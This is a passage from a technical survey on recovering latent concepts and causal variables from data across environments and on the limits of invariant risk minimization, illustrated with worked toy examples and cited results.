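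*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general theorem. Suppose two models produce the same data, and a function τ converts the concepts of one into those of the other. Then τ must turn a permitted concept distribution into another permitted one, and it must be possible to absorb τ into a permitted mixing. The concepts are identifiable up to some set of harmless changes if every function that meets both requirements belongs to that set.

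Linear ICA is a simple example. If the mixing is linear, the latent variables are determined only up to an invertible linear map. Assuming that the variables are independent with equal variance narrows these maps to rotations, and assuming that they are also non-Gaussian leaves only relabelling and changes of sign. Earlier work had the same structure for exact mixing, and Squires and Ravikumar extend it to some kinds of random mixing. Their theorem concerns a single data distribution, but the result of Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggests how to account for multiple environments. Each environment adds a requirement that τ must meet, so an environment is useful only if it excludes some τ that the others permit.

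### Labels, noise and lost information

Most of these results assume that the learner knows which environment each data point came from. If the analyst pools the two countries in equal parts and discards the labels, only one covariance matrix remains, [[3.5, 1], [1, 1]], and the analyst can no longer do the eigenvector calculation. With unrestricted nonlinear mixing, the pooled data are data from one environment, and the percentile construction again produces false solutions.

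A few wrong labels do less damage. If 10% of the photographs from each country carry the other country's label, the variances of size become 1.3 and 3.7. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 2.8, but the eigenvectors stay the same. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for the nonlinear theorems when several variables change at once, because a group that mixes photographs from two countries may no longer have independent latent variables.

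Guessing the missing label from the photograph usually fails, as Hyvärinen and colleagues show with a simple example. If x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and the "label" is x₁ itself, then fixing the label makes z₁ equal to x₁ − z₂, so z₁ and z₂ are no longer independent. They conclude that the label must add information that is not in the data. But guessing can work under stronger assumptions. For example, Kivva and colleagues' result for piecewise affine mixing covers an unlabelled mixture of Gaussian environments.

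Noise can bias the answer if the analyst ignores it. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each pixel in both countries changes the covariance matrices to [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and [[6, 1], [1, 2]], and the eigenvector calculation then returns (1, 0) and (1, 2). The effect of size is still right, but the effect of brightness is wrong, and more photographs will not correct it.

Another environment can solve this problem if the noise is the same everywhere. Subtracting the first country's covariance matrix from the second's removes the noise and leaves [[3, 0], [0, 0]], which points along (1, 0). Subtracting it from the matrix of a third country with latent variances (1, 3) leaves [[2, 2], [2, 2]], which points along (1, 1). Moran and Aragam note that even the ordinary linear model needs extra restrictions to separate the noise from the latent variables. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues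 allows Gaussian noise in nonlinear mixing but assumes the noise distribution is known. With noise, it recovers a range of probable latent values for each photograph instead of an exact value.

Adding environments cannot restore information that the mixing destroys. If the camera recorded only z₁ + z₂, the two countries would give variances of 2 and 5, and each further country would give another variance of the same sum. The analyst still could not work out how large the animal in a particular photograph was. The same problem arises when a dune completely hides a camel. However, latent variables can sometimes be identified even when they outnumber the measurements. Squires and Ravikumar review one such result, a classical one for linear mixing in which at most s concepts are active in any input. The concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if every set of 2s concept directions is linearly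 independent.

The mixing must also stay the same across environments. Suppose size and brightness have variance 1 in both countries, but the second country's cameras double the first pixel value. The calculation treats this difference between cameras as a difference between animals, so it returns roughly (5.2, 1) and (0.8, 1), neither of which is a column of B.

The theory for continuous data does not automatically extend to discrete data such as text. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovering the latent variables from discrete data is possible.

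Apart from the concept-filtering approach, most of these methods also need the latent variables to be independent within each environment, which is implausible for many real causes. If size and brightness have a correlation of 0.5 in both countries, the noiseless calculation returns roughly (6.6, 1) and (1.4, 1) instead of (1, 0) and (1, 1). When variables influence one another, the environments need to differ in a more specific way, such as through an intervention that changes how one variable arises and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

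## Recovering causally connected variables from interventions

Richer pasture tends to produce bigger cows, so pasture richness and cow size are correlated in almost any collection of farm photographs. Methods that assume independent latent variables would return blends of the two. Causal representation learning instead models the cause of the correlation.

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. If z₁ is the richness of the pasture and z₂ is the size of the animal, a simple example is

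z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = z₁ + ε₂,

where the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and have variance 1. Arrows from causes to effects form the causal graph, which here has a single arrow from pasture to size. The analyst sees neither variable, only photographs that mix them, and has to recover both the variables and the graph.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes. For example, a farmer might feed every animal indoors, so that z₂ = ε₂. A soft intervention keeps some of that dependence, as when a feed supplement halves the effect of the pasture and z₂ = z₁/2 + ε₂. The strictest hard intervention, a do-intervention, fixes the variable at one value. A single-variable intervention changes one equation, while a multi-variable intervention changes several. Each intervention creates an environment,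 and the mixing function stays the same in all of them.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to look for variables of this kind. A sink and a mirror often appear in the same photograph, but people still think of them as separate things. Squires and colleagues suggest that variables are conceptually distinct when someone could intervene on each one separately, even if they are statistically dependent.

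Data without interventions cannot reveal causally connected variables. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that the noise terms are always an alternative solution. In the farm example, the noise terms are "pasture" and "size beyond what the pasture accounts for". They are independent, and with a suitably altered mixing function they generate exactly the same photographs.

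### The trace of a single intervention

Squires and colleagues show how interventions solve the problem when everything is linear. Suppose the two pixels are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the same mixing as in the two-country example. The calculation uses the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix. It is a sum with one term for each latent variable, and each term comes from writing that variable's noise as a combination of pixels:

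ε₁ = z₁ = x₁ − x₂, with coefficients (1, −1)

ε₂ = z₂ − z₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂, with coefficients (−1, 2).

Multiplying each list of coefficients by its own transpose and adding the results gives

Θ₀ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] + [[1, −2], [−2, 4]] = [[2, −3], [−3, 5]].

Now suppose the farmer fertilises the poorer fields, so that pastures differ less and the variance of ε₁ falls from 1 to 1/4. A smaller variance means a larger precision, so the first term is multiplied by 4. The second term doesn't change, and the difference between the environments is

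Θ₁ − Θ₀ = 3 · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of (1, −1), so the matrix has rank one. The vector (1, −1) gives the weights that recover the pasture from the pixels, since z₁ = x₁ − x₂. The analyst can find this vector without knowing what the farmer did.

A hard intervention on size leaves a different trace. If the farmer feeds the animals indoors, ε₂ = z₂ = x₂, and its coefficients become (0, 1). The old second term disappears and a new one replaces it:

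Θ₂ − Θ₀ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] − [[1, −2], [−2, 4]] = [[−1, 2], [2, −3]].

This matrix has rank two because the old and new terms point in different directions. Squires and colleagues prove that, for any number of latent variables, a single-variable intervention causes a rank-one change in the precision matrix if the variable has no causes in the model, and a rank-two change if it does. The exception is a soft intervention that changes only the noise variance, which always causes a rank-one change. With 100 latent variables, the precision matrix has rank 100, so a change of rank one or two stands out.

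The rank-one change shows the analyst where to start, and the analyst can then work from causes to effects. In the indoor environment, Θ₂ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Subtracting the pasture matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] from Θ₂ leaves a matrix of rank one, and subtracting any other multiple of it does not. The remainder is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which points along (0, 1), so size is x₂.

Both interventions are needed here. If the farmer only fertilised the fields, the rival solution with two independent variables would fit both environments, because fertilising changes only the variance of ε₁. Squires and colleagues prove that a base environment and one hard intervention on each of the d latent variables are enough, and that in the worst case fewer interventions are not enough.

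They also tried the method on gene activity data from 90,000 lung cancer cells, with different mutations of one gene serving as the interventions. Nobody knows the true latent variables of a cancer cell, so they fitted a model to the data, simulated new cells from it and checked whether the method could recover the fitted model. The method did recover it, but they used between 1 million and 100 million simulated cells.

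### Concepts that stay blended with their causes

Soft interventions are easier to find in nature than hard ones, but they recover less. Suppose that in environment k the size of the animal is

z₂ = aₖz₁ + ε₂,

where the strength aₖ of the pasture's effect differs between environments. Define a blend v₂ = z₂ + cz₁ for some number c. Then

v₂ = (aₖ + c)z₁ + ε₂.

This equation has the same form as the original, with different strengths, so a learner with data from only soft interventions can't distinguish size from the blend. A hard intervention sets aₖ to 0, so the learned variable must also be independent of the pasture, which forces c to be 0 and rules out the blend. If a soft intervention sets aₖ to 0.01 instead, the blend still fits. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, note that soft interventions can be arbitrarily close to hard ones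 and still not give the same guarantee.

The blend can mislead anyone who uses it to measure size. With c = 0.5, a slightly small cow (z₂ = −0.5) on very rich pasture (z₁ = 2) scores 0.5, so it appears larger than average.

A further effect can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the animal's size also determines the length of its shadow, z₃ = z₂ + ε₃. In terms of the blend,

z₃ = v₂ − cz₁ + ε₃,

so the pasture would need its own arrow to the shadow. The true graph has no such arrow. A method that recovers the true graph can therefore reject the blend.

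The literature calls these two levels of ambiguity recovery "up to ancestors" and "up to surrounding parents". Recovery up to ancestors allows a learned variable to be blended with its direct or indirect causes, as in the example of truth and publication type. In the chain from pasture to size to shadow, learned size may contain pasture, and learned shadow may contain both pasture and size. Recovery up to surrounding parents is a stronger guarantee, because it allows blending only with surrounding parents. A surrounding parent of a variable is a direct cause of it that also directly causes everything the variable directly affects. Pasture is not a surrounding parent of size, because it does not directly affect the shadow, so learned size does not contain pasture. Learned shadow may still contain size, because size directly causes the shadow and the shadow affects nothing else in the chain.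 If rich grass also hid part of the shadow, pasture would become a surrounding parent of size, and learned size could again contain pasture.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions alone cannot remove blending with surrounding parents, and they also observe this blending in simulations. Their method recovered the correct graph in about 80% of 160 random linear models with 5 to 10 latent variables. In one model they examined variable by variable, it recovered the variables without surrounding parents accurately but made much larger errors on the others. This is a problem for finding human concepts this way, because many concepts people care about, such as honesty or health, presumably have causes that a rich model would also represent.

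### What the main theorems assume and recover

Optics is not linear, so later work tried to relax the assumption of linear mixing. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) keeps a linear Gaussian causal model but allows almost any smooth, invertible mixing. As with independent variables, subtracting log-densities cancels the unknown mixing term. For Gaussian variables, the remainder is quadratic in the latent variables. Buchholz and colleagues prove that enough of these quadratic functions determine the latent variables up to a linear map, which lets them apply the linear theory.

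*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows general causal relationships but assumes polynomial mixing. It uses do-interventions, which are easy to exploit because the fixed variable stops varying. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues, 2023) also assumes polynomial mixing but needs only soft interventions.

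In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023), Varici, Acartürk and colleagues use the score, which is the slope of the log-density in each direction. Intervening on a single variable changes the score only for that variable and its direct causes. A wrong unmixing spreads the change over more variables, so the method looks for the unmixing where the scores of the fewest variables change between environments. Their follow-up, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), extends the method from linear to general mixing.

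Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for either the causal model or the mixing, but they need two different hard interventions on each variable. With only two latent variables, one intervention on each is enough if the original and altered mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other.

All these results concern interventions on one variable at a time. Jin and Syrgkanis call this unrealistic because the latent variables are unknown and it is unclear how anyone could change exactly one of them. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore allow interventions to be hard or soft, to affect one variable or many, and to have unknown targets. They add that common laboratory techniques such as RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity, are soft interventions.

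The table draws mainly on Ng and colleagues' comparison and leaves out some technical conditions. "Fully" means the variables are recovered up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each one. "Ancestor order" means the method finds which variables are causally upstream of which, but not which of those influences are direct.

| Work | Causal model | Mixing | Environments | Variables | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
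| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard intervention per variable | Fully | Fully |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft intervention per variable | Up to ancestors | Ancestor order |
| Ahuja and colleagues | General | Polynomial | One do-intervention per variable | Fully | Fully |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | One hard intervention per variable | Fully | Fully |
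| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | One soft intervention per variable | No guarantee | Ancestor order |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two hard interventions per variable, known pairs | Fully | Fully |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Polynomial | One soft intervention per variable | Up to ancestors | Ancestor order |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | General | Linear | One soft intervention per variable | Up to ancestors | Ancestor order |
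| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | General | General | Two hard interventions per variable | Fully | Fully |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear | Varied, of any kind | Up to surrounding parents | Fully |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | General | Varied, of any kind | Up to surrounding parents | Fully |

No row combines a general causal model, general mixing, unrestricted environments and full recovery. Each theorem achieves some of these by making stronger assumptions elsewhere, and data alone often can't confirm those assumptions.

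Ng and colleagues recover the arrows with an unusual piece of calculus. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to them is zero. This shows which variables are linked, but mixed derivatives are symmetric, so it does not show which way the arrows point. Third derivatives can help. If a variable has no effects and its noise is Gaussian, the log-density depends on it only through a term of the form

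−(zᵢ − f(causes))²/2σ².

If zᵢ has no effects, differentiating twice with respect to it gives the constant −1/σ², so any further derivative is zero. If zᵢ has effects, it also appears in their equations, and a nonlinear relationship will usually make some third derivative nonzero. The method finds a variable with no effects, treats its neighbours as its direct causes, sets it aside and repeats.

### How many environments it takes

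With hard interventions on one variable at a time, the number of environments needed grows linearly with the number of latent variables. In the linear theory, ten variables need eleven environments, including the base environment, and 1,000 variables need 1,001.

Environments that change many mechanisms at once can provide more information than those that change only one. Jin and Syrgkanis show that d sufficiently varied environments are enough in a linear non-Gaussian model with d latent variables. If each environment is instead a soft intervention on one variable, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to d². A variable with many causes has a separate strength for each cause, and the environments must vary all of these strengths. One varied environment can change the strengths for every variable at once, whereas a single-variable intervention changes them for only one.

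General mixing raises the cost. Ng and colleagues' first condition asks for at least

2n + (number of links) + 1

environments, where n is the number of latent variables and a link joins any two that remain dependent given all the others. The 2n comes from the slopes and curvatures that also appeared in the theory of independent variables, and each link adds a mixed derivative that must vary as well. For 10 variables and 15 links, the total is 36. This recovers only the undirected network and leaves many variables blended with their neighbours.

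To find the arrows, Ng and colleagues need at least

3n + 3(links) + (triangles) − 2(variables with no effects) + 1

environments, where a triangle is a set of three variables that are all linked to one another. If the network of 10 variables and 15 links has three triangles and three variables with no effects, this comes to 73. These counts are what the proof needs, and a cleverer proof might need fewer. The environments must also satisfy the relevant version of sufficient variability, so 73 near-copies would not be enough.

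Lee, Jin and Aragam show in *Beyond identifiability* that a number of environments proportional to log d can be enough in a linear model. Each of the interventions holds several latent variables constant at once, and the analyst does not need to know which ones. For every pair of variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

Five intervened environments can be enough for ten variables. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, so each variable can have its own pair and be held constant only in those two environments. No pair contains another, so the condition is met. Similarly, 13 intervened environments can be enough for 1,000 variables, because there are 1,716 ways to choose six of the 13.

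The analyst can no longer look for a change of rank one, since several variables change together. Lee, Jin and Aragam instead compare the directions in which the data still vary across combinations of environments. They also need data at two noise levels, and each variable's noise must change by a different factor, much as the variances had to in the two-country calculation. They cite Eberhardt and colleagues (2005), who showed that about log d interventions are necessary even if the analyst observes the latent variables directly and knows which ones each intervention changes.

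This result weakens the objection that a model with thousands of concepts would need thousands of carefully separated environments. But it assumes linear mixing without noise and interventions that hold variables constant, and ordinary text or photographs rarely meet these conditions.

### Invariance without causation

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that a learner can find the right variables by using what stays the same across environments. For example, when a farmer changes the size of the animals, the distribution of the pasture stays the same, because size does not affect pasture. The researchers think this stability identifies the pasture, whether or not it came from an experiment.

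In Yao and colleagues' framework, a learner looks for part of a representation that keeps some property, such as its distribution, the same across a chosen set of environments. That part must also preserve all the information about the stable latent variables, since otherwise a representation that always returned zero would pass. They prove that the learner then recovers each block of stable variables separately from everything else, though the variables within a block may be mixed together. To recover a single variable, the learner needs some combination of invariances that isolates it. They also show that 30 existing identification results are special cases.

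They tested the idea with a "nintervention", an operation that makes no causal sense. In a chain of three variables, they gave the middle variable a new distribution but kept the third dependent on the middle variable's old value. On the farm, this would mean changing every animal's size while its shadow stayed the same length. The distributions of the first and third variables did not change. A standard method for interventional data recovered both, with R² scores (the share of variance explained) of 0.86 and 0.87, while the middle variable scored 0.07.

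The low score for the middle variable agrees with the theory. Variables that change are not generally identifiable from the invariance, although they can be if they are independent of the stable ones and the encoder loses no information.

Recovering the causal graph requires more than invariance. A learner can use a stable distribution to identify which part of the representation is pasture and which is size, but not to determine which affects the other. Yao and colleagues say the analyst needs explicitly causal assumptions for that, for example that the environments come from real interventions.

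This argument is fairly encouraging for the hope that broad training determines what a model's concepts mean, because stable patterns are much more common in ordinary data than controlled experiments are. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows which environments share an invariance. It also requires another form of sufficient variability, namely that anything depending on a changing variable breaks the invariance.

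Yao and colleagues also report a success on real data. They used videos of ants in groups of three, some of which had been exposed to a chemical, and trained a model to detect grooming so that they could estimate the chemical's effect. They penalised differences in the model's prediction error between videos. When annotators had labelled only a minority of the videos, a moderate penalty reduced the relative bias of the estimated effect from 100% to 20% on average. A very strong penalty made the results worse. The experiment shows that enforcing an invariance can be useful, but it can't show that the model recovered the true latent variables, because nobody knows what they are.

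### A test with real light

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test in which the true variables are known. Their apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two polarizers in between. The polarizers are filters that block more or less light depending on the angle between them. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angle of each polarizer. A method has to recover these five settings from the camera's pictures and, in some tests, other sensor readings.

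The task is simple by the field's standards. The pictures show little more than a coloured disc of light, and a small neural network can imitate them convincingly. When Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures labelled with the settings, it recovered all five reliably. So the pictures contain enough information to recover the settings, and the question is whether a method can do so without labels.

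They first tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues. They chose the settings according to a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the theory requires, and intervened once on each of the five variables. The method learned from 10,000 pictures from each of six environments. The average correlation between the learned and true variables was 0.285. When the researchers replaced the real pictures with ones from a noise-free simulator using the same settings, the correlation rose to 0.891, and the average number of errors in the learned causal graph fell from 7.6 to 2.

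The method failed to recover the true causal graph from the real pictures, and five training runs that differed only in their random starting points produced very different graphs.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds errors, and the size of these disturbances depends on the polarizers. The theory of Buchholz and colleagues covers noise that is simply added to the picture, but their implementation assumes none. This explanation fits the good result in the simulator, which used the same settings and interventions. A version of the method designed for noise might do much better.

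The second method compares several views of the same scene, such as a picture and a sensor reading, and tries to recover what they share. It recovered the lamp's colour from the pictures and the light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles, even though one view measured an angle almost directly. The encoder for that sensor learned the angle, but the encoder for the pictures did not.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of pictures and a record of which variable changes at each step. Its learned variables explained on average only 9% of the variance in the corresponding true variables on real data and 12% on simulated data, so noise in the real tunnel can't be the main reason for the poor results. The view-based method also did about as badly on simulated data as on real data. Gamella and colleagues can't say whether the architecture, the amount of data or something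 else in training caused these two failures. They left out a procedure used in the original CITRIS work to select good models, because it requires the true variables.

The test is narrow. The experimenters choose the settings, so the causal relationships between them are artificial, and the tunnel can test only assumptions about how latent variables become data. The test covers one method from each of three families, chosen partly because their code was available. Gamella and colleagues also stress that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, so failures are more informative than successes. Even so, if a method fails with five variables and a coloured lamp, there is little reason to expect it to work on photographs of farms. The results do not affect the identifiability theorems, because those describe what unlimited data and perfect optimisation would determine when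 the assumptions hold.

Later work addresses parts of the problem. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos with known causal variables, so researchers can test methods on harder scenes and still check the answers. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from the light tunnel for a different task, predicting how changing the red light affects a light sensor when the polarizer angles are hidden. The model receives the light settings and sensor readings as separate measured variables, so the task does not involve recovering them from an image.

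## Invariant risk minimization and its limits

Telling cows from camels doesn't require recovering the strength of the sun or the position of the animal. It only requires keeping the animal's shape, which has the same relation to the label "cow" in every environment, and dropping the greenness of the ground. Greenness is an environmental feature, meaning its relation to the label changes between environments.

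Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the cow example, has this narrower aim. Even if it succeeded completely, the network could still recode shape in any invertible way.

### Looking for a regression that stays the same

The idea behind invariant risk minimization comes from invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016). Invariant causal prediction is a method for finding which of several measured variables directly cause an outcome. If the environments don't change how the outcome arises, its relation to its direct causes is the same in all of them, even when other variables change. The method therefore regresses the outcome on every subset of the variables and keeps the subsets whose residuals have the same distribution in every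 environment. Under the method's assumptions, any variable that appears in all the remaining subsets is a direct cause.

With 20 variables, there are more than a million subsets to test. The method also needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write that in practice the subsets that pass the test often have few or no variables in common.

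Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the search for a stable regression with three quantities. In farm terms, let X₁ be the richness of a cow's pasture, Y the cow's size and X₂ the price it fetches:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares gives these coefficients:

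| Regression of Y on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

When the regression uses both variables, the coefficient is 1/(σ² + 1) on pasture and σ²/(σ² + 1) on price. Price closely tracks size, and its coefficient grows as pasture becomes a poorer guide. Only the regression on pasture alone has the same coefficient in both environments.

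That regression is also far less accurate on the training data. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the regression on both variables has an error below 1 in each. An analyst who will work only in these two environments should use the price. But if every price in a new market with another currency were one million, the regression on both variables would predict a size above 900,000.

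Arjovsky and colleagues point out that several existing methods fail on this small problem. A model trained on the pooled data relies on the price. So does a model trained to minimise the error in the worst training environment, because this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. Keeping only features with a stable distribution would discard the pasture, whose variance doubles. Invariant causal prediction fails because the variance of the leftover errors also changes between environments.

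### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ and a final layer w. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible final layer for Φ in every training environment.

A predictor that meets this condition is an invariant predictor. For the usual measures of error, the condition means that the average label for inputs with a given representation is the same in every environment. A representation that discards all information about the input can meet it too, which is one reason the objective also includes prediction error.

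The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking one candidate representation requires a separate optimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself. The first term is the ordinary training error. In the second term, w is a dummy final layer, a single number that multiplies every prediction. If the derivative at w = 1 is zero, making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. Squaring the derivative penalises it whether it is positive or negative. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and setting λ = 0 leaves ordinary training.

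In the farm example, predicting size from pasture alone gives a derivative of zero in both environments. Predicting it as 0.97 times the price gives 0.72 in the first environment and −0.45 in the second, because the predictions are slightly too large in one and slightly too small in the other. For a general prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is twice

σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

This can be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b² and the square bracket are both zero. Then b = 0 and a is 0 or 1, and the error term rules out a = 0. So two environments are enough here, provided λ is large enough to outweigh the much better fit from using the price.

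Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a more general result for linear models. Let d be the number of dimensions in the data, and let r be the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. If a predictor is invariant across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, it is invariant across all environments that preserve the average relation between the label and its causes. For d = 10 and r = 5, eight environments are enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

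Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, is nonlinear. They labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

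Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey digits reached 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRMv1 came fairly close to not using colour.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues used test performance to choose the training settings for IRMv1 but not for the ordinary networks. When both methods used random settings, IRMv1 still had much lower squared error on this problem. But if its settings had been chosen using only the training environments, the selected model would have had a higher test error than always predicting zero.

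### Predictors that pass the test for the wrong reason

Two environmental features can each have an unstable relation to the label even when some combination of them has a stable one. Suppose a photograph's background has two such features, greenness and haze, each with variance 1 among the photographs of each animal. In the first country, cow photographs average 2 for greenness and 1 for haze. In the second, they average 1 and 2. Camel photographs average the negatives of these values in each country. The sum of greenness and haze then averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so the same final layer is optimal in both.

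This blend can also predict the label better than the animal's shape does. If shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, again with variance 1, a predictor that uses only shape misclassifies 16% of the photographs, while one that uses only the blend misclassifies 1.7%. The best predictor that satisfies IRM's condition therefore relies on the background, and it may fail badly in a country where these relations are reversed.

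If a third country had averages of 0 and 1, neither this blend nor any other would be stable across all three. A third country with averages of 3 and 0 wouldn't help, because its sum is also 3. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version for linear mixing. If the environments outnumber the environmental features and vary suitably, the method keeps only the invariant features. If the environments don't outnumber those features, and their averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the best predictor without them. Photographs surely have far more environmental features than most datasets have labelled environments.

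For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on nearly all the training data. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, wide enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside the balls but keeps all features outside them, where the predictor gives the same answers as one trained in the ordinary way.

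With 1,000 environmental features, fewer than one training example in a trillion needs to fall outside the balls, so the penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different test environment, nearly every example falls outside. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong about 97% of the time.

This proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. Still, the predictor scores almost as well on the objective as the intended predictor, so something other than the objective would have to rule it out.

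Kamath and colleagues demonstrate a further weakness of IRMv1 with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, the digit class and the colour. The label is +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table compares ordinary training, exact IRM and the limit that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

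| Method | Prediction when digit and colour both indicate +1 | Prediction when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The predictor learned by IRMv1 depends on the colour more than the one learned by ordinary training. When digit and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second, so IRMv1's prediction of 0.96 is too high in both. When the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its prediction of 0.29 is too low in both. Scaling all the predictions up would increase the error in the first case and reduce it in the second by the same amount. The derivative of the error with respect to the scale is therefore zero, and IRMv1 accepts a predictor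 that exact IRM would reject.

All three predictors choose the class indicated by the digit, so they are all 90% accurate, and the damage here is to their confidence. Adding any number of environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time gives the same result. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding coloured digits, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

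Very large networks can make the penalty uninformative. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that IRMv1's penalty cannot exceed a certain multiple of the training error. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

### Features that never vary separately

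Kostin and colleagues give an example in which the environments differ too little for IRM to have any effect. Their variables concern skin cancer, but the same equations work for the farm. Pasture and feed both affect a cow's size, and size affects both the cow's price and the length of its shadow. Every noise term has variance 1, and the two training countries differ only in their average pasture.

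Prices are set in the same way in both countries, so nothing in the data distinguishes price from a cause of size. The best regression on all four variables gives each a weight of 1/3 in both countries. It satisfies IRM's condition, and IRM returns the same predictor as pooling the data. Now suppose that in a new country the pasture, the feed and the price each shift upwards by an amount t. The changes in pasture and feed really do make the cows larger, but the change in price does not, so the squared error becomes

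1/3 + t²/9.

For t = 6 this error is 4.3. A predictor without the price would have an error of 1/2 for any t. Invariant causal prediction doesn't find that predictor either. It returns pasture alone, because pasture is the only variable that all the surviving subsets share. The error of a predictor that uses only pasture also grows with t.

A feature whose relation to the label never changes in training looks invariant, whether or not that relation would hold elsewhere. If 85% of cow photographs showed grass in every country, and the camel photographs were equally consistent, greenness would pass IRM's test, and adding ten more countries with the same proportions would not change the result. If greenness and haze always changed together, the data might rule out each one alone but still allow a combination of the two. The same problem arises with two goals that call for the same actions throughout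 training.

Whether an invariance extends to new environments depends on how they relate to the old ones. Kamath and colleagues describe a smoothly varying family of environments in which a learner can't determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family, even from infinitely many training environments, if those all come from one part of it. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities follow an analytic function, whose values in a small region fix its values everywhere, two environments are almost always enough for exact IRM. Nobody can check from the training data that real environments follow such a function.

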